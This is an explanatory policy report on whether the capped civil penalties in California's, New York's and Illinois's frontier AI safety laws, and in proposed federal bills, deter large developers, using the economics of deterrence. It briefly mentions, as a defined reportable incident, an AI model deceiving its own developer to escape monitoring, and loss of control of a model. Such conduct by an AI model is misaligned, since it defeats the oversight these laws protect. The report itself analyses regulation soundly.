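# Whether capped public enforcement can deter large AI firms from safety violations

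## The capped penalties in American frontier AI laws

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed similar laws on the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is their plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

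If the company breaches one of these duties, the state's attorney general can sue it for a civil penalty. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since some of these companies earn billions of dollars a quarter, it is not obvious that such a penalty gives them any additional reason to comply.

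### Civil penalties, caps and the right to sue

A civil penalty is money that a company must pay the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Damages, by contrast, go to the person who suffered a loss and depend on the size of that loss. A cap is the largest penalty a statute allows for one violation. Courts can impose less, and all three frontier AI laws make the amount depend on the severity of the violation, but the penalty can't exceed the cap however severe the violation is.

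Under agency-only enforcement, only a public body, such as an attorney general, may sue over a violation. The alternative is a private right of action, which lets injured people, or others named in the law, sue the violator themselves. None of the three states created one. People injured by an AI system can still bring ordinary claims, for example for negligence, and the Illinois law expressly leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged. However, they cannot use the frontier AI law itself to sue a developer for ignoring its framework or concealing an incident.

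The doubt about deterrence comes from combining a cap with agency-only enforcement. The maximum penalty does not grow with the size of the company or the harm, and the chance of having to pay it depends on one office with limited staff and many other laws to enforce. If that office never learns of a violation, or chooses to spend its lawyers' time on other work, no one else can sue to enforce the law.

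The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in $1 million, the amount of the lower cap, in about 18 hours. A company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter takes it in in about 13 minutes. The laws target catastrophes that cause at least $1 billion of property damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, in a single incident. The lower cap is a thousandth of that damage threshold. None of this proves that the caps are too low, though the comparison with revenue shows why the question needs a proper calculation. A company does not gain its whole revenue by skipping a report, and if compliance costs $200,000 and the state is certain to catch the violator, a $1 million penalty is more than enough to deter the violation.

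### What the three laws penalise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the only one of the three laws already in force. Its penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four failures, sets the cap, and allows only the attorney general to sue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats the list almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same and adds a fifth failure, not having the yearly independent audit that only Illinois requires.

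New York and Illinois also have a second, much smaller penalty. Large frontier developers there must file a statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact. A company that operates a frontier model without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which a state office can impose after a hearing, without going to court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York penalty, and the Illinois Act sets the same amount.

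| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or non-compliant documents | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
| False or misleading statements about risk or compliance | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
| Unreported critical safety incidents | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
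| Missed independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Penalised |
| Cap for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who may sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who is liable to these penalties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
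| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Section 22757.15 caps California's penalty at $1 million per violation for every company, regardless of its previous violations. Some online summaries incorrectly give a higher cap for repeat violators or very large violations.

Several duties in these laws bind every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses mention only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with a new model. The duty to report incidents also applies to all of them. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue therefore faces no penalty under these clauses for neglecting either duty.

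The definition of a critical safety incident narrows the reporting duty further, so a company may break no law by staying silent about a serious near miss. Under the state definitions, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. A model's deception of its own developer to escape monitoring counts without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

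A developer's breach of its own framework is the violation closest to actual safety practice, since the others concern paperwork, statements and reports, but the developer writes the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), described the bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for developers' disclosures. A framework must cover a list of topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous and the protection of unreleased model weights, so a nearly empty document would not comply. But a company that commits to precise tests and limits gives the attorney general much more to enforce than one that commits to "appropriate" measures. The penalty therefore slightly favours vague promises, and a higher cap would strengthen that effect unless the state also set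 minimum standards for the content.

All three clauses provide only for monetary penalties. They do not authorise a court to order a company to publish its framework, follow it or withdraw a model. Gluck's comparison lists injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) among the remedies in New York, but section 1427 as revised in April 2026 contains only the civil penalty. The clauses also do not define whether each document, day or model counts as a separate violation, which greatly affects the total a company could owe.

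### How the caps fell

The low figures result from a series of reductions. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The same committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. The attorney general could have recovered up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, even the cheapest would have carried caps of about $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

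The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would also have let the attorney general seek more than financial penalties. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have ordered the full shutdown of a model, or the deletion of the model and its weights, and awarded damages to the people affected. SB 1047 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm, whereas SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it handles such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the starting point for SB 53.

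SB 53 originally capped penalties at a fixed $10 million. By the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025, the cap had been cut to $1 million. The committee listed this cut among about a dozen changes that Wiener had accepted "to address opposition concerns". At that point, two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported it.

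New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums that SB 1047's percentages produce for a $100 million model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that cut the caps to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster says the amendments bring the act closer to California's law and may make it easier for developers to comply in several states at once. Illinois enacted the same two caps in July 2026. Both states thus followed the $1 million figure that California's legislators had reached as a concession.

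Uniformity is a good reason to give the three laws the same definitions, documents and thresholds, because each difference means extra work for a company's compliance staff, but it is a weak reason to lower a penalty. A company that complies pays no penalty in either state, so it does not need the two caps to match, and New York kept a higher cap for repeat violations anyway. Proportionality is a stronger argument for the cuts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, and a $10 million penalty for an incomplete document could seem excessive. However, the laws already make the amount depend on severity, so the cap matters only in the worst cases.

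Those who want stricter rules start from the companies' incentives. The committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that such firms "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter dates from June 2024, so it does not address the later cuts, but if its premise is right, a tenfold reduction in the penalty for a violation is a step in the wrong direction. Other changes to SB 53 strengthen the objection. The same round of amendments removed the bill's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and its whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers also no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, only to send confidential summaries to a state office. An auditor, a contractor or an outside reader of those assessments might have noticed a violation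 and told the attorney general. The amendments therefore reduced both the likely size of a penalty and the chance of incurring one.

Illinois brought the audits back, and its bill still met little opposition. The *Daily Herald*, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, that it passed the state House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. The companies may have supported the bill because penalties of this size do not worry them, but their support is equally consistent with intending to comply, and so caring little about the cap, or with preferring a tolerable state law to an unpredictable one. Lawyers who advise businesses take the fines seriously. Fisher Phillips's *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* called them "steep", and Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warned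 of "substantial fines" for companies that cross the thresholds without preparing. For a firm that has only just passed $500 million in revenue, several violations at $3 million each would be noticeable.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed national rules that would change both the penalties and the states' role. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long, and four other representatives, two from each party, joined in releasing it.

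The draft kept California's figure of $1 million per violation but counted each day as a separate violation. Federal and state attorneys general could also have asked for injunctions. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that this might be less strict than the state laws, which have no clear daily limit for a continuing violation and so might allow several penalties for a single day. That is possible, but the draft looks considerably stricter for a long-running failure. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 100 days would have faced up to $100 million in penalties. To win more than $1 million for the same failure in California, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that one missing document amounts to more than one violation.

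In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act) in the House of Representatives. The bill is based on one part of the earlier draft, as the *Washington Examiner* reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. To become law, it needs approval from both chambers and the president's signature.

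The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the daily penalty of up to $1 million for breaches of its transparency and reporting rules, and applies it to all frontier developers, not only the large ones. Very large developers face the same daily penalty if they obstruct or neglect their duties under a second set of rules, which require licensed outside organisations to assess their safety measures at least every six months. A developer counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The U.S. attorney general and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' reports can sue, and can also seek an injunction. The bill's reporting duty is also broader than the states', because it counts theft of model weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident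 even if nobody is hurt.

The largest departure from the state laws is a power to block a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

- A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally receives notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
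- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on the basis of a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, again with each day counted separately. If a developer's model earns more than $10 million a day, that fine alone would not cancel the profit from continuing. But the bill also requires a court to order compliance once the government shows a violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs others to do so, faces up to ten years in prison, a penalty the company cannot take on for an executive as it can a fine.

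Both proposals would also override state law, which has been their most disputed part. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The sponsors of the new texts argue for one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, who supports both, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill would replace fifty different state regimes with clear and uniform rules. Roll Call noted that Trahan had already faced considerable pushback over the idea.

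The two overrides differ in scope. The discussion draft would have stopped states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to most affect laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date and covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which account for most of what the three states penalise. But it bars states only from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, and the bill does not define "new". If "new" means created after the federal law takes effect, the three states' penalty clauses would survive alongside the federal one. If it means any obligation that federal law does not already impose, parts of those clauses would fall, starting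 with duties that have no federal equivalent.

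## How to calculate whether a penalty deters

Economists usually treat a decision to break the law as a comparison between the violator's gain and the expected penalty. The approach goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. The assumption is at least as plausible for a large company as for a burglar, since the company employs lawyers and finance staff who can make the comparison properly.

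### The deterrence condition

Suppose a company would gain g by violating a duty. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) counts as gain not only revenue but also the money a firm saves by leaving out a precaution, such as pollution control equipment. If the state penalises the violation, the company pays F. The penalty probability, p, is the chance that this happens, and it covers every step from someone noticing the violation to a court imposing the penalty.

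A company that complies gains nothing and pays nothing. A company that violates the duty gains g and loses F with probability p, so on average it ends up with g − pF. It therefore complies if

p × F > g

and violates the duty if g is larger. The product p × F is the expected penalty. This reasoning assumes that the company keeps its gain even when the state catches it, which suits the purely monetary penalties in the three state laws.

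The condition also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a 25 percent chance of losing $1 million equivalent to a certain loss of $250,000. Few people think about their own savings this way, but the assumption is a reasonable starting point for a company with billions in revenue. Shavell (2003) notes in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* that economists usually expect risk aversion to fall as wealth rises.

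Suppose, for illustration, that a violation has a 25 percent chance of being penalized and that the penalty is $1 million, the most California allows for one violation. The expected penalty is then $250,000. That should deter a company that would save $200,000 by skipping a duty, but a company that would save $300,000 can expect to come out $50,000 ahead.

Suppose the violation is worth $50 million, perhaps because it lets the company release a model earlier. Dividing that gain by the 25 percent chance of a penalty gives $200 million, the penalty that would just cancel it. Under a $1 million cap, the state could reach that total only by counting 200 separate violations. A risk-neutral company would not care whether the state had to prove all 200 in one case or each separately, provided each carried a 25 percent chance of a penalty, because expected penalties add up.

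| Penalty probability | Gain that one $1 million penalty just cancels | Gain that one $3 million penalty just cancels | Penalty that cancels a $50 million gain | Violations needed at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $1 billion | 1,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $750,000 | $200 million | 200 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $100 million | 100 |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $50 million | 50 |

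The last row matters most for the capped laws. Even if the attorney general caught every violator, a single $1 million penalty could not deter a violation worth more than $1 million.

If courts sometimes penalise companies that have complied, compliance no longer reduces the risk of a penalty to zero, so it is worth less to the company. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry that surveys the field, that wrongful penalties and wrongful acquittals both weaken deterrence. If a compliant company faces a 5 percent chance of a penalty and a violator faces 25 percent, compliance reduces the risk by only 20 percentage points, and the $1 million penalty deters violations that would gain the company up to $200,000 instead of $250,000. Wrongful penalties are more likely where a duty is vague. A developer that has promised "appropriate" testing in its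 frontier AI framework may believe in good faith that it has kept the promise and still lose in court.

### Harm divided by probability

The deterrence condition gives the penalty that stops a violation, but it does not show which violations are worth stopping. Economists answer that with a second formula. If an act causes harm h and the penalty probability is fixed at p, the efficient penalty is

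h ÷ p

because the expected penalty is then p × (h ÷ p), which equals h. A violator facing this penalty bears, on average, the full cost of the harm and will go ahead only if the gain is larger still. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of an act that causes $1,000 of harm and that the state detects a quarter of the time. The efficient fine is $4,000. They trace the rule to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789. If imposing the fine costs the state money, their later survey adds that cost to the formula.

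Most violations of the frontier AI laws would cause no immediate harm, though a violation such as omitting a safety test may increase the risk of a catastrophe. For such cases, Shavell bases the penalty on the expected harm instead of the actual harm. If enforcement is certain, an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of damage calls for a penalty of $100. The three state laws mostly work this way, since a company can owe a penalty for a missing document or a broken promise whether or not anyone is hurt.

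To use this formula, the state has to know how likely the harm is. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $100,000, and with a penalty probability of 25 percent the efficient penalty is $400,000, well within the $1 million cap. If the increase is one in 100, the expected harm is $10 million and the efficient penalty is $40 million, which is 40 times the cap. Nobody can currently estimate such small probabilities with much confidence, so the formula can justify almost any cap, depending on the estimate used.

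It is often better to calculate the penalty from the offender's gain. The harm formula is designed for acts that are sometimes worth committing, so it lets people go ahead when their gain exceeds the harm. But society would like to stop some acts altogether, such as tax evasion and many common crimes (Kaplow 1989, *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*). Becker showed that if every offence does more harm than good, and if catching and punishing offenders costs nothing, the best policy is to set punishments high enough to eliminate the offence. The penalty then has to exceed g ÷ p, and the exact size of the harm no longer matters.

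The same is true of a clear duty that a company can satisfy at a known cost. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a precaution that costs $700 and prevents $1,000 of harm. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the harm formula gives a fine of $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than the expected fine. A fine much higher than $4,000 would do no damage either, because a firm that takes the precaution never pays it, provided courts make no mistakes.

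The duties to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents fit this second model better. The legislatures require every large frontier developer to do both, with no exception for companies that would profit greatly from concealing an incident. The caps should therefore be judged by whether they exceed a company's gain from a violation divided by the probability that it is penalized. The likely harm still matters when deciding how much public money to spend on enforcement.

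However, if a penalty only just exceeds this figure, a small underestimate of the gain can stop it from deterring. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings the violator $1,000 and causes $1 million of harm. If a court sets the penalty at its estimate of the gain, and that estimate is $950, the violator profits by $50 even when enforcement is certain. If the court bases the penalty on the harm instead, its estimate can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of dollars and the penalty will still deter the act. Outsiders will rarely know exactly what a developer gained by delaying a report or cutting a test short, so penalties for dangerous violations need a wide margin above the estimated gain.

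### High fines and rare detection

So far the penalty probability has been fixed. A state can raise it by hiring investigators and lawyers, but this costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker saw that a state can therefore spend less on enforcement and deter a risk-neutral offender equally well. If it doubles the fine and halves the probability, the expected fine stays the same.

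In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a state that fines offenders $4,000 and catches 25 percent of them can raise the fine to $10,000 and catch only 10 percent. The expected fine is $1,000 in both cases, so offenders' behaviour doesn't change, but the state spends less on enforcement. The state can make the same trade with any fine below the offender's wealth, so the best fine equals everything the offender owns. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) contains the full proof.

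Their 1984 model also shows that some underdeterrence is efficient. When the expected fine equals the harm, the last people it deters would gain almost as much as the harm they would cause. Stopping them achieves very little, and the state can save money by letting them go ahead. This doesn't justify keeping the fine low, as the $1 million cap does, because the argument is for spending less on detection when the fine is already as high as possible.

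When offenders differ in wealth, the model supports a larger fine for richer ones, because they can pay enough to be fully deterred, while poorer ones cannot, and the higher fine costs society nothing. Under the frontier AI laws, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue faces the same penalty cap as one with $60 billion.

Almost no country follows Becker's advice to its conclusion, and economists have several explanations for why it would be wrong to do so.

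Shavell compares a 20 percent chance of paying $1,000 with a 40 percent chance of paying $500. Both have an expected value of $200, but a risk-averse person fears the first more. This makes high fines more effective, but it also increases the burden of risk on people who aren't deterred, which economists count as a loss to society. The best fine can therefore be far below the maximum. In one of Shavell's illustrations, it might be $300 for a person whose wealth is $10,000. Kaplow showed that this holds even for acts that are never desirable, because a state can rarely afford to deter everyone. But he also showed that the argument is unlikely to justify a fine so low that raising it slightly would add only a trivial burden of risk. A $1 million penalty for a company with billions in revenue seems to be a clear example.

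Fairness is a more serious objection. Most people think that a punishment should match the seriousness of the act, whatever the chance of escaping it. Shavell suggests that they see a $10 or $20 fine for littering as about right, and the $200 that a low chance of detection might call for as excessive. Becker also acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe, in which case a higher fine reduces the penalty probability. An attorney general who asked for $200 million over one incomplete transparency report could meet the same reluctance.

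The fairness argument is less straightforward for companies. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine on a firm falls partly on shareholders and customers, whom few people would hold responsible. That could be a reason to limit the fine, or to penalise the responsible managers directly.

A third objection concerns marginal deterrence, economists' term for the effect of penalties on how much harm a violator does. Someone who is going to break the law may still choose how much harm to do. A firm can discharge a little or a lot of a pollutant into a river, and a kidnapper can free or kill the victim. If the less harmful act already carries the maximum penalty, the violator faces no extra penalty for the worse one. Penalties should therefore rise with harm, and those for minor violations have to stay well below the maximum.

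Marginal deterrence is usually an argument against very high fines for small offences, but it also counts against a low cap. If the probability of a penalty is 25 percent, the efficient penalty reaches $1 million once the expected harm reaches $250,000. Above that point, every violation carries the same $1 million maximum. A developer could owe at most that amount for failing to report an incident, whether it injured one person or killed 40. Courts must consider severity, but they cannot penalize the two cases differently if both already warrant more than the cap. An attorney general could restore part of the difference in expected penalties by investigating the gravest cases harder, as police can with kidnappers who kill, but only until detection is certain.

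### What remains when the penalty is capped

Becker's method works because the fine can rise to make up for rare detection. A cap prevents that. Shavell describes the same problem for people with little money. Someone who owns $5,000 and would gain $100 from an offence cannot be deterred if the chance of a penalty is 1 percent, because the highest possible expected penalty is $50. A cap puts a wealthy company in the same position, because the law limits the fine even though the company could pay far more.

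Since F is fixed, only two quantities can still increase. One is the probability of a penalty, which the state can raise by paying for investigators, audits and technical experts, or by rewarding companies that report themselves. But it cannot exceed 100 percent, so a state that starts at 25 percent can at most quadruple the expected penalty. For the violation that gains the company $50 million, the expected penalty would rise from $250,000 to $1 million, which is still $49 million less than the gain.

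The other quantity is the number of violations the state can count, which has no fixed upper limit. Under a $1 million cap per violation, a $200 million penalty requires at least 200 violations. The three state laws do not define the unit of violation, so the count depends on how a court reads them. If a court treats a company's failure as a single violation, better enforcement can make the capped penalty large enough to deter the company from skipping routine paperwork to save money, but not from a violation worth tens of millions of dollars.

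A low cap also reduces the deterrence a state gets for each dollar it spends on detection. Suppose a state could raise the probability of a penalty from 25 to 50 percent by spending $2 million on staff. That would raise the expected penalty for one violation by $250,000 if the penalty is $1 million, and by $25 million if it is $100 million. A legislature that lowers the cap therefore needs more enforcement to achieve the same deterrence.

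### Why a capped penalty may deter more than the formula implies

The formula includes only the penalty, but a company that is caught also has to pay its lawyers, and Polinsky and Shavell count such defence costs as part of what a violator bears. It may also lose customers, employees or government contracts. If these other losses come to L, the company compares its gain with p × (F + L), and no statute caps L. With a 25 percent probability, a $1 million penalty and $4 million of other losses, the threshold rises from $250,000 to $1.25 million. To deter the $50 million violation, however, the other losses would have to exceed $199 million, so nearly all the deterrence would come from these losses.

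The higher cap for repeated violations in New York and Illinois adds to deterrence. A company that has paid one penalty can face up to $3 million the next time, which at the same probability would deter violations that gain it up to $750,000. The first penalty therefore hurts the company beyond the payment itself, because it makes later violations riskier. Polinsky and Shavell consider this kind of escalation useful where deterrence is otherwise too weak.

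Many companies also comply because their employees think they should. According to Polinsky and Shavell, norms work through guilt, pride and the approval or disapproval of others, and can sometimes control behaviour reasonably well without any law. At an AI developer, engineers who care about safety might refuse to sign a false report even if the company would profit from it. But Polinsky and Shavell add that norms can fail when private gains are large enough to outweigh moral incentives, or when other people never see the conduct and so cannot disapprove of it. Concealing a serious incident shortly before a major release could meet both conditions.

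### Why it may deter less

Polinsky and Shavell note that violators often settle with the state before trial. They argue that settlements weaken deterrence, because a violator settles only if it prefers that to risking a trial. A state can offset this by raising the penalty, but only up to the cap. In the example, a company that expects to settle for $400,000 whenever the state catches it faces an expected penalty of $100,000, not $250,000.

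The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although individual managers make the decisions. Suppose a head of product will receive a $2 million bonus if a model is released this quarter. The company would pay any penalty, perhaps after that manager has left, so the release may be a bad bet for the company and still a good one for the manager. Conversely, a compliance officer who might lose their job over a violation, and would receive no share of the profit, has a strong reason to be more careful than the company needs.

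In theory, the company can close this gap itself. If it expects to pay for the harm its employees do, it has a reason to supervise them and to write contracts that reward care. It may then make no difference whether the state fines the company or the employee, since the company can reimburse an employee's fine or deduct its own from a bonus. A capped penalty weakens the first premise of this argument. If the company expects a penalty of at most $250,000 for a violation, it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention unless the violation would also lose it money in other ways.

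Under an employment contract, a company can take away pay and bonuses, but it cannot take more than the employee has. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out this limit in a 1993 paper and summarise it in their 2008 survey. They argue that where employees can cause far more harm than they could pay for, the threat of prison may be worth having even if the company could afford the right fine. The three state penalty clauses contain no prison terms, and the federal FRONTIER Act would reserve them for people who wilfully break an order restricting a model.

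Deterrence depends on how likely a company thinks a penalty is, so mistaken beliefs can strengthen or weaken it. In the example, a company that believes the probability is 50 percent will be deterred from violations worth up to $500,000, and one that believes it is 5 percent only from those worth up to $50,000. Shavell notes that enforcement agencies rarely publish such probabilities, and that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. The frontier AI laws are so new that even a careful legal department has little to base an estimate on. That uncertainty may make companies cautious at first, but the effect could fade if several years pass without a case. Even if a state then hired more investigators, companies might take time to notice and adjust.

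### When a fine becomes a price

*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, defines a price as what someone pays for doing something permitted, such as a fuel tax, and a sanction as what someone suffers for doing something forbidden, such as a speeding fine. As the teaching site Living Economics summarises the argument, a sanction makes a person's costs jump at the legal limit, while a price does not. The jump keeps most people on the right side of a reasonable rule, so setting the right standard may matter more than setting exactly the right penalty. Prices work better where the cost of compliance varies greatly from one person to another, since each can then decide how much to pay.

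Cooter's theory offers some support for modest penalties, but only if the jump in expected cost from breaking the rule is large enough to notice. An expected penalty of $250,000 is a substantial jump for a company that could save $100,000 by missing a reporting deadline. But it is only 0.5% of a $50 million gain, and a company that considers only money will treat it as another cost of the release.

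The best-known evidence that a small fine can work like a price comes from Israeli day-care centres. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private centres in Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child at six randomly chosen centres for delays of ten minutes or more. The fine was about $2.70, and the monthly fee was about $380. The other four centres were the control group. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

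Late arrivals increased at the six centres that fined parents, from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. After the fine ended, the average rose to almost 19. At the four centres without a fine, it drifted down from 10 to about 8 over the study. In a follow-up with ten centres and data on individual families, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again found that a 10-shekel fine increased lateness and that removing it did not reverse the change. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

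Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations in their first study and could not rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. Parents did not know at first what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They could infer from a small fine that nothing worse was coming. The other is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Either explanation can account for why lateness did not return to its earlier level after the fine was removed.

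The result does not mean that fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Later survey experiments found that fines reduced lateness, but they recorded what people said they would do in the same situation, which is weaker evidence than what parents did. *Fee vs Fine* describes an experiment in which participants could take money and faced a penalty of the same value, either as a fee before taking it or as a fine afterwards. Some took more when there was a penalty, and others stopped taking money. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect.

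Unlike frontier developers, parents who came late were certain to be noticed, and they had an informal relationship with the teachers that a company does not have with an attorney general. The information explanation applies to developers more easily than the one about norms. A developer that once worried vaguely about how a state might react to a hidden incident can now read that the attorney general may seek $1 million per violation under the new law. But parents thought the day-care fine was the worst that could happen, whereas a developer still has to consider lawsuits by injured people, how its customers will react and whether stricter laws will follow. The experiment therefore gives reason to suspect that a small penalty could weaken other motives for compliance, but it is little evidence that the frontier AI laws will do so.

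Even if a company treats the penalty as a price, its willingness to pay does not make the violation acceptable. Shavell gives the example of a firm that could spend $10,000 to prevent $25,000 of pollution damage. The firm has $100,000 in assets and a 5 percent chance of being penalized, so its expected penalty is at most $5,000. It will therefore pollute, even though preventing the damage would leave society $15,000 better off. A firm's willingness to pay shows that a violation is worth more than the harm it causes only if the penalty covers the full harm and every violator has to pay. A capped penalty with uncertain enforcement may meet neither condition.

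## Estimating what a developer gains from a violation

The deterrence condition depends on the gain from a violation, which is what a company would earn by breaking a duty minus what it would earn by complying. Developers don't publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate them from revenue, staff costs and release dates.

### Revenue and the ability to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI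 counts only its own share of the income from some partners. Quarterly revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed $100 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds, but most of that came from advertising.

All three companies can easily pay the penalties. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A $3 million penalty is about 0.002 percent of that.

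The estimate should include only the revenue and costs that the violation changes, not the developer's total revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, but a company that is losing money can still gain from a violation if complying would increase its losses. A very profitable company may gain almost nothing by leaving a page out of a report.

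### Duties that cost mainly staff time

Writing a frontier AI framework or a transparency report takes staff time, but large developers already do much of this work. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices it and many competitors already followed. A developer can meet the transparency duty with its system card, the document that many companies publish with a new model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Neither source estimates the cost of the remaining work, and the committee's analysis gives no dollar figure for developers' costs.

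Suppose five people spend three months on the documents, and each costs the company $500,000 a year. The work then costs $625,000. If the company would have done four-fifths of it anyway, it saves only $125,000 by ignoring the law. A 25 percent chance of a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $250,000, which is enough to deter it. If the company would have done none of the work otherwise, it saves the full $625,000 and the same penalty is too small. The cap may therefore be high enough for these duties largely because companies had adopted the practices before the law required them.

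Three trade associations told the committee that $1 million was excessive for a possible "paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their objection is reasonable for honest mistakes, because a company gains little from them beyond what it saves by checking less carefully. But a right to correct every violation would also protect a company that deliberately left out a document and supplied it only when the attorney general asked.

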